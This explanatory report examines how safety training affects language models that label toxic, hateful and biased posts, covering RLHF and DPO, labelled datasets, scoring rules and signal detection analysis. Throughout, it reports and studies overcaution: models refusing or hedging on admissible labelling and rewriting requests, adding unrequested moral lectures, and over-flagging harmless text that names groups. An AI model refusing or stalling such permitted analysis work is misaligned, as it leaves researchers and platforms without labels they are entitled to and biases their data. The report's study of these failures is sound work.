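# How safety training affects language models that classify toxic and biased text

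## Labelling toxic text with a language model, and the ways it can go wrong

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models can also label text. For example, someone gives the model a social media post, asks whether it is hateful, and stores the answer. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, three researchers at Caltech, write that online platforms use language models to flag harmful posts, and that social scientists use them to sort survey answers, interviews and political speeches that teams of trained coders used to sort. AI developers also use one model to grade the output of another. Bad labels can therefore lead a platform to remove a harmless post or leave up an abusive one, and can lead researchers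 to report a trend that isn't in the data.

Most language models used to label toxic text have gone through safety alignment, which is training that teaches a model to avoid harmful output, often by refusing. This can interfere with labelling, because the model has to read a post to judge whether it is hateful. The model may then decline to give a usable label (a refusal), or give the label along with unrequested warnings and moral advice (a partial refusal). It may also give a wrong label. Over-flagging means labelling harmless text as toxic, hateful or biased, and under-flagging means labelling toxic, hateful or stereotyped text as harmless. Models made these errors before alignment too, so an error by an aligned model is not by itself evidence that alignment harms labelling, and on some tasks aligned models label more accurately.

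### One request from start to finish

A request to judge or label supplied text, without writing anything new and harmful, is an analysis task. For example, one player in an online game might type "you are awful at this" to another, and a short program then wraps the message in an instruction. In the experiments for *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez put the classification question first, in some runs with a definition of the label, then the message, then the word "Answer:". The prompt ended by requiring two lines in a fixed format. One starts with PREDICTION and gives the label or its negation, and the other starts with CONFIDENCE and gives a number from 0 to 100.

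If all goes well, the model returns two lines, such as "toxic" and 85. A second program finds the word after PREDICTION and enters 1 in a spreadsheet for "toxic" or 0 for "not toxic". At this scale nobody reads the replies. If the model instead returns an apology and a refusal to engage with insulting language, the program finds no PREDICTION line. It then leaves the cell empty, resubmits the message or fills in a default, depending on a choice the programmer made earlier, perhaps without much thought. A cruder program that searches the whole reply for the word "toxic" would find it in "I can't discuss toxic content" and label the message toxic. Partial refusals cause less trouble, at least when the label is where the program looks for it and the moral commentary comes afterwards.

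### What the training rewards

Every language model used to label toxic text starts with pretraining. The developer feeds it text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The resulting base model has seen a great deal of abuse and discussion of abuse, but it has not yet been rewarded for answering questions. Given a labelling request, it may continue with another labelling request instead of a label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is different from doing what a user asks.

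Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, had three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which hired contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the developers trained the base model, GPT-3, to reproduce them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a separate reward model to predict these rankings. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Learning from rankings like this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Classification made up only 3.5% of the customer prompts in the ranking data, against 45.6% for generating text. Much of the tuned model's behaviour as a labeller must therefore have carried over from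 other kinds of request.

The link between a score and a preference is a simple formula. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used the score directly as the reward, minus a very small penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour.

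*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can spoil everything that follows. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that does not need a reward model. The developer trains the model directly on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. This raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the model. Recent recipes often add another stage. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model and checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is right.

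These methods can train any behaviour that the examples and preferences reward, whether or not it concerns safety. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, collected preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any task they liked and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply, so that training could push the model away from it. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A preference model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other.

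Helpfulness tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, whereas safety alignment rewards it for avoiding harm. The two need not conflict when a model is asked to label text. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that a harmless assistant should "not be offensive or discriminatory, either directly or through subtext or bias". This rule covers what the assistant itself writes, so it can label somebody else's post "hateful" without breaking the rule. But refusing to label the post doesn't break the rule either, and refusal is easy to learn. Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on the prompts meant to provoke harm. Some of their earlier models had been trained so heavily for harmlessness that they recommended therapy whenever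 a user expressed any displeasure. The data showed the models what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to answer a delicate request well.

Developers have since tried to change that incentive. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes replacing a yes-or-no judgement on the request with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness. In theory this should suit labelling, where the output is nearly always safe, but the gains the paper reports are on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends.

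"Aligned" is therefore a loose description of a model, and a comparison between aligned and unaligned labellers has to specify the training stage and the data. Olmo 3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, is an example. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), its recipe has 2.1 million supervised examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs, and both sets mix safety material with chat, mathematics and other content. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the model itself answered unsafely at each stage. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.0% for the ordinary instruction-following version. DPO, the preference stage, raised it again, and the final version ended at 3.9%. On a second test, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after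 supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the final version. Nearly all of the change came with the supervised examples, and the preference stage partly reversed it. These rates don't measure how well any of the versions would label a post.

The cleanest design compares models that differ only in their safety data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes models trained with RLHF on helpfulness data alone and others trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Outsiders rarely get access to both. Casanova and colleagues studied nine instruction-tuned models, and they say they cannot tell whether their findings reflect limited ability or deliberate safety constraints, or which training stage caused them.

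### What the labels mean

Toxicity is the broadest of the usual labels. A well-known definition, from the Jigsaw comment data, covers any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hate speech is narrower because it must attack people for their race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or a similar trait. "You are awful at this" may be toxic in a game, but it is not hate speech in any setting. Some text falls between the two because it is offensive without being hateful, such as the coarse words common in rap lyrics or slurs that members of a group use among themselves.

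Implicit hate speech conveys hostility to a group through sarcasm, euphemism or insinuation, without slurs or openly hateful words. A stereotype ties a group to a trait, and it can be implicit, explicit or even flattering. The sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" contains no offensive words, so a labeller that looks only for those will label it non-toxic, but most listeners will take it to imply that women are less qualified.

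Four collections of English text, all with labels attached, recur in the research:

- Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, built the corpus known as SBIC: 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with judgements of offensiveness, the group targeted and the stereotype implied, written out in words.
- ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, gathered 22,584 tweets, mainly from American hate groups and their followers, and sorted the implicit hate into six types, of which stereotypes and misinformation are one.
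- Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, with 98.2% free of profanity and slurs.
- Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, marked as hate speech, offensive or normal, with the target group and the words that justified the decision.

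The correct answer in these collections is whatever the annotators decided, usually by majority. Pairs of annotators for SBIC agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time. In HateXplain, three annotators chose three different labels for 919 posts. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a later check of 597 HateXplain test posts, out of 1,922, on which a classifier had disagreed with the label. Two specialists reread those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. That is 17% of the whole test sample, though the specialists looked only at the disagreements. When a language model scores 80% on such data, some of the 20% counted as wrong may be annotator errors.

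The definition in the instruction also matters. Casanova and colleagues gave their models definitions borrowed from other datasets. Narrow definitions of hate speech made the models under-flag posts by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions of toxicity made them over-flag by 9 to 13. On one set of comments from the Fox News website, average accuracy was 78.4% with a definition of hate speech written for Twitter and 61.6% with a definition of toxicity written for games. In effect, the wording changed the decision threshold, which is how much evidence of toxicity a model needs before it flags a text, but it barely changed the models' stated confidence. Over-flagging can therefore come from a badly chosen definition rather than from safety training, so a fair test of safety training has to hold the definition fixed.

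### When a refusal is a mistake

A safe model should refuse some requests, such as one to make a user-supplied hateful post more persuasive. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) separates correct refusals from false ones using three functions, each equal to 0 or 1. Let x be the whole input, including both the instruction and the quoted content, and let y be the model's reply.

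- t(x) = 1 if the content is toxic.
- g(x) = 1 if the request is inadmissible, for example because it asks the model to endorse hate or incite harm.
- r(y) = 1 if the reply is a refusal.

A false refusal is a refusal (r(y) = 1) of an admissible request (g(x) = 0), and a correct refusal is a refusal (r(y) = 1) of an inadmissible one (g(x) = 1). By design, neither definition depends on t(x), the toxicity of the text. "Is this post hateful?" is an admissible request whether the post is a death threat or a cake recipe, so refusing to answer is a false refusal in both cases. A request to write abuse about the people in a neutral news story has t(x) = 0 and g(x) = 1, so declining it is a correct refusal.

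Im and colleagues designed the scheme to study refusals in detoxification, the rewriting of toxic text in neutral words. It also works for labelling, where the case for answering is if anything stronger, because a labeller does not have to reproduce any part of the post. Their rule of counting a partial refusal as a refusal is less suited to labelling. It makes sense for rewriting, where a lecture spoils the rewritten text, but in a labelling pipeline the same reply may contain a good label. Two studies can therefore report different refusal rates for identical behaviour if they count partial refusals differently.

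### Scoring the answers

Besides accuracy, three measures describe how well a model detects hateful posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, so under-flagging lowers it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, so over-flagging raises it.

Precision also depends on how common hate is in the sample. If half of all posts were hateful, a labeller with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 15% would have a precision of about 86%. In one of the Twitter collections that Casanova and colleagues used, hate speech makes up 5.8% of the tweets. The same labeller's precision there would be about 27%, so almost three in four of its flags would fall on harmless tweets. A program that never flagged anything would be 94.2% accurate on that collection.

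All of these measures assume that the model gave an answer, so refusals complicate them. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 posts, 500 hateful and 500 harmless. It refuses to label 100 of the hateful posts and 20 of the harmless ones. It correctly labels 360 of the remaining 400 hateful posts and 408 of the remaining 480 harmless posts, and flags the other 72 harmless posts as hateful. That makes 768 correct labels, but the model's accuracy depends on how one counts the 120 refusals.

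| Treatment of refusals | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.3% | 90% | 83.3% | 15.0% |
| Counted as errors | 76.8% | 72% | 83.3% | 14.4% |
| Read as "hateful" | 86.8% | 92% | 83.3% | 18.4% |

Leaving refusals out means dividing 768 by the 880 answered posts. Counting them as errors means dividing by all 1,000, which gives strict accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly. Reading a refusal as "hateful" adds 100 true positives and 20 false positives. This rule is based on the idea that a model mostly refuses posts it has recognised as hateful, which is true of five out of six refusals in this example. Precision stays the same only because the flagged posts happen to be hateful in the same proportion as the refused ones. The false positive rate is slightly lower in the middle row than in the top row only because the 20 refused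 harmless posts are included in the total but were not flagged.

Suppose a second model never refuses and labels 410 of the 500 posts in each group correctly. Its accuracy is 82% under every rule, so whether it beats the first model depends on how refusals are counted. It scores lower when refusals are left out (82% against 87.3%), higher when they count as errors (82% against 76.8%), and lower when they are read as "hateful" (82% against 86.8%). A researcher who needs a label for every post should prefer strict accuracy, while a platform that passes each refusal to a human moderator can reasonably look at accuracy on the answered posts and budget for moderating the rest. Dropping refusals without reporting how many there were is hard to defend, because the refused posts are not a random sample. Here the first model refused 20% of the hateful posts and 4% of the harmless ones, so the answered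 posts are an easier set with less hate in it.

Excluding refusals can also distort published results. Casanova and colleagues took posts that six models had labelled wrongly and gave each model three more chances, first with examples, then with a definition, then with a request to reconsider. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, corrected the largest share of its errors, 35.8%. But 78.8% of its sampled posts were excluded because the model refused to classify them, according to a note to the results. If those posts counted as uncorrected, its rate would be about 7.6%, lower than the published rate of any of the other five models.

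## When the model refuses to give a label

A model can fail to label a post without refusing. Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, asked sixteen language models whether social media posts were offensive, then sorted the replies that contained no usable answer. Besides refusals, they found replies that gave both labels, repeated the post or the question, or called the post hypothetical. Some of these replies leave an empty cell in the data, which a researcher can count, but the program that reads the replies records others as ordinary labels, so the error goes unnoticed.

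### How a reply can fail

A full refusal gives no label, and it doesn't have to include an apology. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) separates direct refusals, which state that the model can't or won't answer, from indirect ones, which offer something else instead. A model that responds to a racist post with advice on reporting abuse has refused indirectly. Sometimes the model never replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent harmful requests to sixteen models. A safety filter blocked 2% of the requests, and the researchers received only an error message. A labelling program could easily treat the error as a network fault and send the post again.

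A partial refusal still contains the label. Models sometimes say they won't do a task and then do it anyway, so Li and colleagues classify a reply by whether it does the task, regardless of any stated refusal. Under that rule, "I'm not comfortable with this language, but yes, the post is hateful" counts as an answer.

The remaining kinds of reply are stranger. In one that Dönmez and colleagues print, the model calls a post offensive because it insults women, then calls it not offensive because it expresses an opinion. In another, the model describes the post as not real and not reflecting anybody's views, without labelling it. A third model continues the conversation in the post, replying "Yes, I do play basketball." A program that reads only the first word would record that post as offensive.

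What ends up in the spreadsheet depends on how the program looks for the label.

| Reply | Program that expects the label in a fixed place | Program that searches the reply for keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | Leaves the cell empty | Leaves the cell empty, or records "offensive" if the refusal contains that word |
| Partial refusal | Records the label if it is in the right place | Records the label, or discards the reply if it finds "I can't" first |
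| Both labels | Records whichever label is in the right place | Records whichever label it looks for first |
| Remark that the post is hypothetical | Leaves the cell empty | Usually leaves the cell empty |
| Repeated question | Leaves the cell empty | Finds both labels in the question and records one of them |
| Error from a safety filter | Tries again or leaves the cell empty | Tries again or leaves the cell empty |

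Counting refusals is also hard. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of cybersecurity requests, used a program that searched for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to". The program agreed with the majority of human judges on 80% of replies and counted more refusals than they did. People also have trouble agreeing on partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted 500 replies to adversarial prompts, and their agreement was 97% for refusals but 49% for partial refusals. Published rates of full refusal are therefore fairly trustworthy if people or a good classifier did the counting, but rates of partial refusal are much less so.

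### Sixteen models in 2024

Dönmez and colleagues took their posts from SBIC and left out those that annotators had marked "maybe offensive". The larger set, which they call hate speech, had 2,407 offensive and 1,940 non-offensive posts. The smaller set, of subtler slights called microaggressions, had 95 offensive and 87 non-offensive posts. They tested sixteen models, all with instruction or chat training. Fourteen were open models from the Dolly, OPT-IML, Falcon, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Mistral families, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

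Each model received every post in three prompt templates. The first asked for a yes or no, the second also asked for a brief explanation, and the third told the model to start with "Yes, because" or "No, because". A program then compared the replies with lists of phrases such as "the post is not offensive" and counted any reply that matched none of them as an erroneous response.

The study scored the models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Most did badly, staying below 0.6 on both the hate speech and microaggression sets. Calling every post offensive would have scored 0.55 on the first and 0.52 on the second. The GPT models did best, with scores up to 0.87, and Mistral-7B came close despite its small size. Llama-2-13B, the middle-sized chat model in Meta's Llama 2 family, did worst, with 0.16 on hate speech.

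Llama-2-13B scored so low mainly because close to 80% of its replies were unusable. Refusals made up about 48% of all its replies on average, ranging from 34% to 63% depending on the template. Another 10% or so repeated the post or the prompt. The model also remarked that a post was hypothetical more often than any other model did. When it did give a label on the hate speech set, the label was usually right, with a precision of 0.79 for "offensive" and 0.76 for "non-offensive". Based on the published recall figures, it correctly labelled about 8% of that set when asked for a plain yes or no, 16% when also asked to explain, and 24% when told how to begin its reply.

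The 48% figure may be somewhat too high. In the paper's example of a refusal, the model says that it is just an AI without personal opinions and that its goal is "to provide a neutral assessment", which could be the preamble to an answer. Several of the other printed replies break off mid-sentence, so a length limit may have cut some replies off before the model gave a label. If the model had been allowed to finish, some of these might have counted as partial refusals.

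No other model came near this rate. Falcon-40B refused about 5% of the time on average, with no refusals under some templates and about 10% under others. Two of the Vicuna models and the smallest and largest Llama 2 models refused occasionally. The Dolly models often gave both labels. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 produced one unusable reply each, and neither seems to have come from an overactive safety rule. GPT-3.5-turbo's reply was a request for the content of a tweet that the post only mentioned. GPT-4 declined to judge a joke about a Black man that had no punchline, and Dönmez and colleagues accept that refusal as reasonable.

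The wording of the prompt also changed the labels that models gave when they did answer. Llama-2-70B found 8% of the offensive posts in the hate speech set when asked for a plain yes or no, and 78% when also asked for an explanation.

Every model in the study is now years out of date, and the results don't isolate the effect of safety alignment because the study had no untuned versions for comparison. But they do show that refusal rates can differ widely within a model family. The 7B and 70B Llama 2 chat models seldom refused, while the 13B model refused about half the time. A researcher who had tested one size could not have assumed that another would behave the same way.

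The same study looked at profanity and stereotypes. It used word lists to find 1,522 posts with swear words and, among the rest, 1,043 with words associated with stereotypes. Annotators had called the profane posts offensive more often than the others, and the posts with stereotype words slightly more often than posts with neither. Many of the models exaggerated the difference for profanity. OPT-IML-1.3B called hardly anything offensive unless it contained profanity, and even the GPT models flagged profane posts more often than the annotators had. The best models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and OPT-IML-30B, erred the other way on posts with stereotype words, failing to flag some that annotators had found offensive.

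Profanity made Llama-2-13B fail even more often, and the model labeled all the remaining profane posts "offensive". The word lists are imprecise, since a post can contain a word associated with a stereotype without expressing the stereotype. Still, the results suggest that models don't refuse posts at random.

### Refusal rates in 2025 and 2026

Most newer models refuse far less, with some large exceptions such as GPT-5. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,178 posts that each combined text with an image, 462 of them hateful. The prompt cast the model as an expert safety classifier and asked it to choose one of five kinds of hate or "not hate". GPT-5 refused to label 261 posts (22.2%), and 259 when asked only whether the post was hateful. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models refused none, and three Qwen models refused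 fewer than 1% each. Sun and colleagues reran replies that had failed for technical reasons, such as broken formatting, so these should be real refusals.

GPT-5's refusals followed the offensive words in a post more closely than the correct label. The study also recorded whether each post's text and image would be hateful on their own. GPT-5 refused about 40% of the posts whose text was hateful by itself, and fewer than 9% of the others. It refused only one of the roughly 360 posts whose text, image and combination were all harmless. Its refusal rate was highest, at about two thirds, for posts whose text and image each looked hateful but whose combined meaning was not, for instance because the post was satire.

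Sun and colleagues also tried ARCADE, a method in which one model argues that a post is hateful, a second argues that it is not, and a judge decides. With GPT-5 as the judge, refusals fell from 261 to 77. For the models that had refused nothing, the number rose from zero to six, probably because Qwen3-VL-Plus argued both sides in every run and its provider's interface rejected six of the posts. A method that uses several models can therefore fail if any one of them does.

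Models often refuse to rewrite hateful text. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to build ParaDeHate, a collection of hateful posts paired with harmless versions. They chose this model because it complied with 16 of 20 trial requests, while GPT-4o complied with 14. On the full set of 11,905 posts, it refused 4,103 (34%). A second, more detailed prompt recovered 474 of these, and the team dropped the other 3,629, leaving 8,276 pairs. In the later experiments by Im and colleagues, nine models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of English detoxification requests, and the source of the posts mattered as much as the model. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the posts in one collection and 32.5% of those in HateXplain, which names far more social groups.

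Refusal rates are low on milder text. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models polish tweets about contested topics such as abortion, atheism and feminism. Eight of the models refused between 0.3% and 1.9% of the time, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna at 0.45%. The ninth, gpt-oss-20b, refused 8.9%. When the models turned single-sentence arguments into posts, gpt-oss-20b's rate fell to 1.1% and every other model's was below 1%. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.6% of the tweets in this study, but it refused to classify 78.8% of the sampled posts in the correction experiment by Casanova and colleagues. These two figures don't conflict, because the texts and tasks differ, but they show that a model's refusal rate means little without naming both.

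No study appears to have published a refusal rate for the newest frontier models on plain toxicity labelling. The closest evidence is in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which used two current Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to label comments from news sites on a four-level scale. Haiku labelled about 1.25 million of them. The analysis kept only threads in which every comment had a label. It dropped 7,717 of 278,684 threads, all but one because an earlier comment was missing from the source file. So Haiku can hardly have refused often, unless Yue and Vance resubmitted the comments it had refused.

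Sonnet labelled a smaller sample. Yue and Vance left out 198 threads, about 1.4%, because Sonnet responded to at least one comment in each without choosing an option. Such a response isn't necessarily a refusal. The comments are also fairly mild (raters judged 7.6% of them toxic), so these results provide little evidence about posts from hate sites.

Recent models still refuse some labelling tasks at high rates. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked models to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names, then compared the answers with the voters' self-reported race. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused outright for 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for another 29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 91% of them. Guessing a stranger's race is a more questionable task than judging a post, but the missing labels cause the same statistical problem.

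### What dropping the refused posts does to the data

Researchers usually drop refusals. Sun and colleagues left them out of their scores, and Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them to avoid biasing the results. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, trained a separate classifier to find and remove refusals from a collection of rewritten toxic texts in four languages. Dropping refusals is safe if they are very rare or equally likely for hateful and harmless posts. Otherwise, it changes the proportion of each in the data.

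Let p be the true share of hateful posts, a the share of hateful posts that the model refuses, and b the share of harmless posts that it refuses. Among the posts that remain, the share of hateful ones is

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

For any p between 0 and 1, p′ equals p only when a and b are equal. If the model refuses a larger share of hateful posts than of other posts, p′ is too low, and collecting more posts does not correct it.

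In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused to label 152 of the 462 hateful posts (a = 32.9%) and 109 of the 716 harmless ones (b = 15.2%). Hateful posts made up 39.2% of the test set but only 33.8% of the posts that GPT-5 answered. A researcher who dropped the refusals would therefore have underestimated the share of hateful posts by more than five percentage points, even if every label had been correct. On a platform where 5.8% of posts are hateful, the same refusal rates would give an estimate of 4.6%, about a fifth too low.

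Excluding refused posts can distort comparisons more than totals. Suppose that 10% of the posts in each of two forums are hateful. The hateful posts in the first forum use open slurs, and the model refuses to label 40% of them. Those in the second rely on insinuation, and the model refuses 5%. In both forums, the model refuses 2% of the harmless posts and labels everything else correctly. Once the refused posts are excluded, the first forum appears to be 6.4% hateful and the second 9.7%, so the measured rate is about a third lower in the first forum even though the true rates are equal.

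A similar problem arose when Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled voters' race from their names. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Pipal and colleagues found that the model's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, in part because the voters it labelled "Unknown" were disproportionately older Black voters. Filling in the missing labels with a tool that labels everybody removed this part of the error, but not the part that came from wrong labels.

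Excluding refusals also makes the model look more accurate. GPT-5's published accuracy at naming the kind of hate was 80.5%, the highest of the nine models when each worked alone. But that figure covers only the 917 posts it answered, and it got 738 of those right. Its strict accuracy, which counts refusals as errors, was 62.6%, which would put it eighth. GPT-4o, which refused nothing, scored 74.4% on both measures. The published measure also understates how much ARCADE improved GPT-5's results. Published accuracy rose by about 6 points, to 86.9%, while strict accuracy rose by nearly 19 points, to 81.2%.

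Even when someone else labels the cases a model refuses, the model has to be compared fairly with other labellers. Pipal and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, while pyethnicity, an older tool trained on voter records, was correct for 78.5% of all voters. When they kept only the half of pyethnicity's answers with the highest confidence scores, its accuracy rose to 94.1%, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from labelling fewer voters.

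A model trained on the labels or rewrites gets no examples from the refused posts. Yuan and colleagues justify dropping these posts by saying that they may be meaningless or too toxic to rewrite, and that human annotators skip some texts too. But annotators skip a text because they judge that it can't be rewritten, and a refusal from GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that. At least some of the refused posts could be rewritten, since the second prompt recovered 474 of them.

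The team then trained a smaller model on ParaDeHate, and a toxicity classifier passed 95% of its rewrites. But the test posts came from the same 8,276 pairs, so it is unknown how well the smaller model would handle the 3,629 posts that GPT-4o-mini would not rewrite. If those posts are the most toxic, they are also the ones a platform most needs rewritten.

A researcher who can't have the refused posts labelled by hand can still report how much they might affect the estimated share of hateful posts. One estimate counts every refused post as harmless and another counts every one as hateful. If the other labels are right, the true share lies between the two. For GPT-5 and the 1,178 posts, the estimates are 26.3% and 48.5%, a wide range that contains the true figure of 39.2%. The single estimate of 33.8% leaves out the 261 refused posts and doesn't show how much they might change the result.

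## When harmless text is flagged as hateful

A harmless post wrongly labelled "hateful" is harder to find than a refusal. A refusal leaves an empty cell that a researcher can count, but a wrong label looks like a correct one until someone rereads the post. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home" as an example of text that confuses language models. The headline has no slur and expresses no hostility, but it names a group and describes an attack.

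Common triggers of over-flagging include named groups, sensitive topics, quoted hateful words, slurs that a group uses among its own members, and cues about who is speaking. A model may flag such text because it flags almost anything slightly suspicious, or because it can't distinguish the text from real hate. Raising the decision threshold helps in the first case, but in the second it mostly replaces false alarms with missed hate.

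### A low threshold or a weak ability

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a model tells hateful posts from harmless ones and how readily it flags posts as hateful. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Applied to hate speech, the theory treats a model as if it gave each post a single score and flagged every post above a threshold. Hateful posts tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. The distance between the two sets is the sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), and the position of the threshold is the criterion, c.

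Both come from the hit rate (also called recall) and the false alarm rate (also called the false positive rate).

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model flags hateful and harmless posts at the same rate. When c is 0, the model misses hateful posts at the same rate as it flags harmless ones. When c is negative, it flags harmless posts at a higher rate than it misses hateful ones, and a positive c means the reverse.

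Suppose one labeller flags 90% of hateful posts and 40% of harmless ones. The z values are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about −0.5. Another flags 70% of hateful posts and 16% of harmless ones. Its z values are 0.52 and −0.99, so d′ is again about 1.5, but c is about +0.2. The first labeller raises two and a half times as many false alarms, but it is no worse at telling hateful text from harmless text. With a higher threshold, it would behave much like the second and miss more hate. The formulas assume that the scores for hateful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, so d′ and c are approximations for real models.

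Real models come close to this example. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The items included ToxiGen statements, chatbot requests and descriptions of immoral acts. For each item, the model chose option A to flag it as unsafe or option B to leave it alone. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

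| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 84.8% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 40.3% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 27.2% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9% | 15.1% | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 9.8% | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 80.6% | 9.7% | 2.2 | +0.2 |

Mistral-7B flagged far more harmless items than Qwen2.5-7B, mostly because its threshold for flagging was lower. Llama-3.1-8B flagged nearly everything, harmful or harmless. Its problem was more serious because it distinguished the two so poorly (d′ = 0.4) that no threshold would have made it a good labeller.

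Some of this over-flagging came from the answer format. The harmless half of XSTest consists of requests that merely sound dangerous. When Hu swapped the answer letters so that B meant "flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while its miss rate rose only from 0% to 3%. The model was apparently strongly biased toward answering A. With the same swap, OLMo-2-7B went from under-flagging to over-flagging on two of the three benchmarks Hu rechecked.

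The format also seems to have suppressed refusals, which were common when Casanova and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B. In Hu's test, only 2 of the models' 8,388 outputs lacked a readable answer.

### Named groups and sensitive topics

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B (the chat version), Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo on Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen. Each prompt included six labelled examples and used one of five formats: a yes-or-no question, a choice between A and B, a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral", a question that also asked for an explanation, and one that also asked whom the text targeted.

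Llama-2-7B and Mixtral mostly had much higher recall than precision on Latent Hatred and SBIC, a sign that they flagged too much harmless text as hateful. Mixtral's gap ranged from 20 to 50 points across formats on Latent Hatred and exceeded 40 points in three of the five formats on SBIC. Llama-2-7B did worst when it had to fill in a blank, and its recall and precision were close when it had to explain its answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not over-flag and leaned slightly towards missing hateful text.

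The gaps were generally much smaller on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its harmless items, which don't combine sensitive groups with sensitive topics as items in the other two datasets often do. One harmless ToxiGen item, for example, is about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century.

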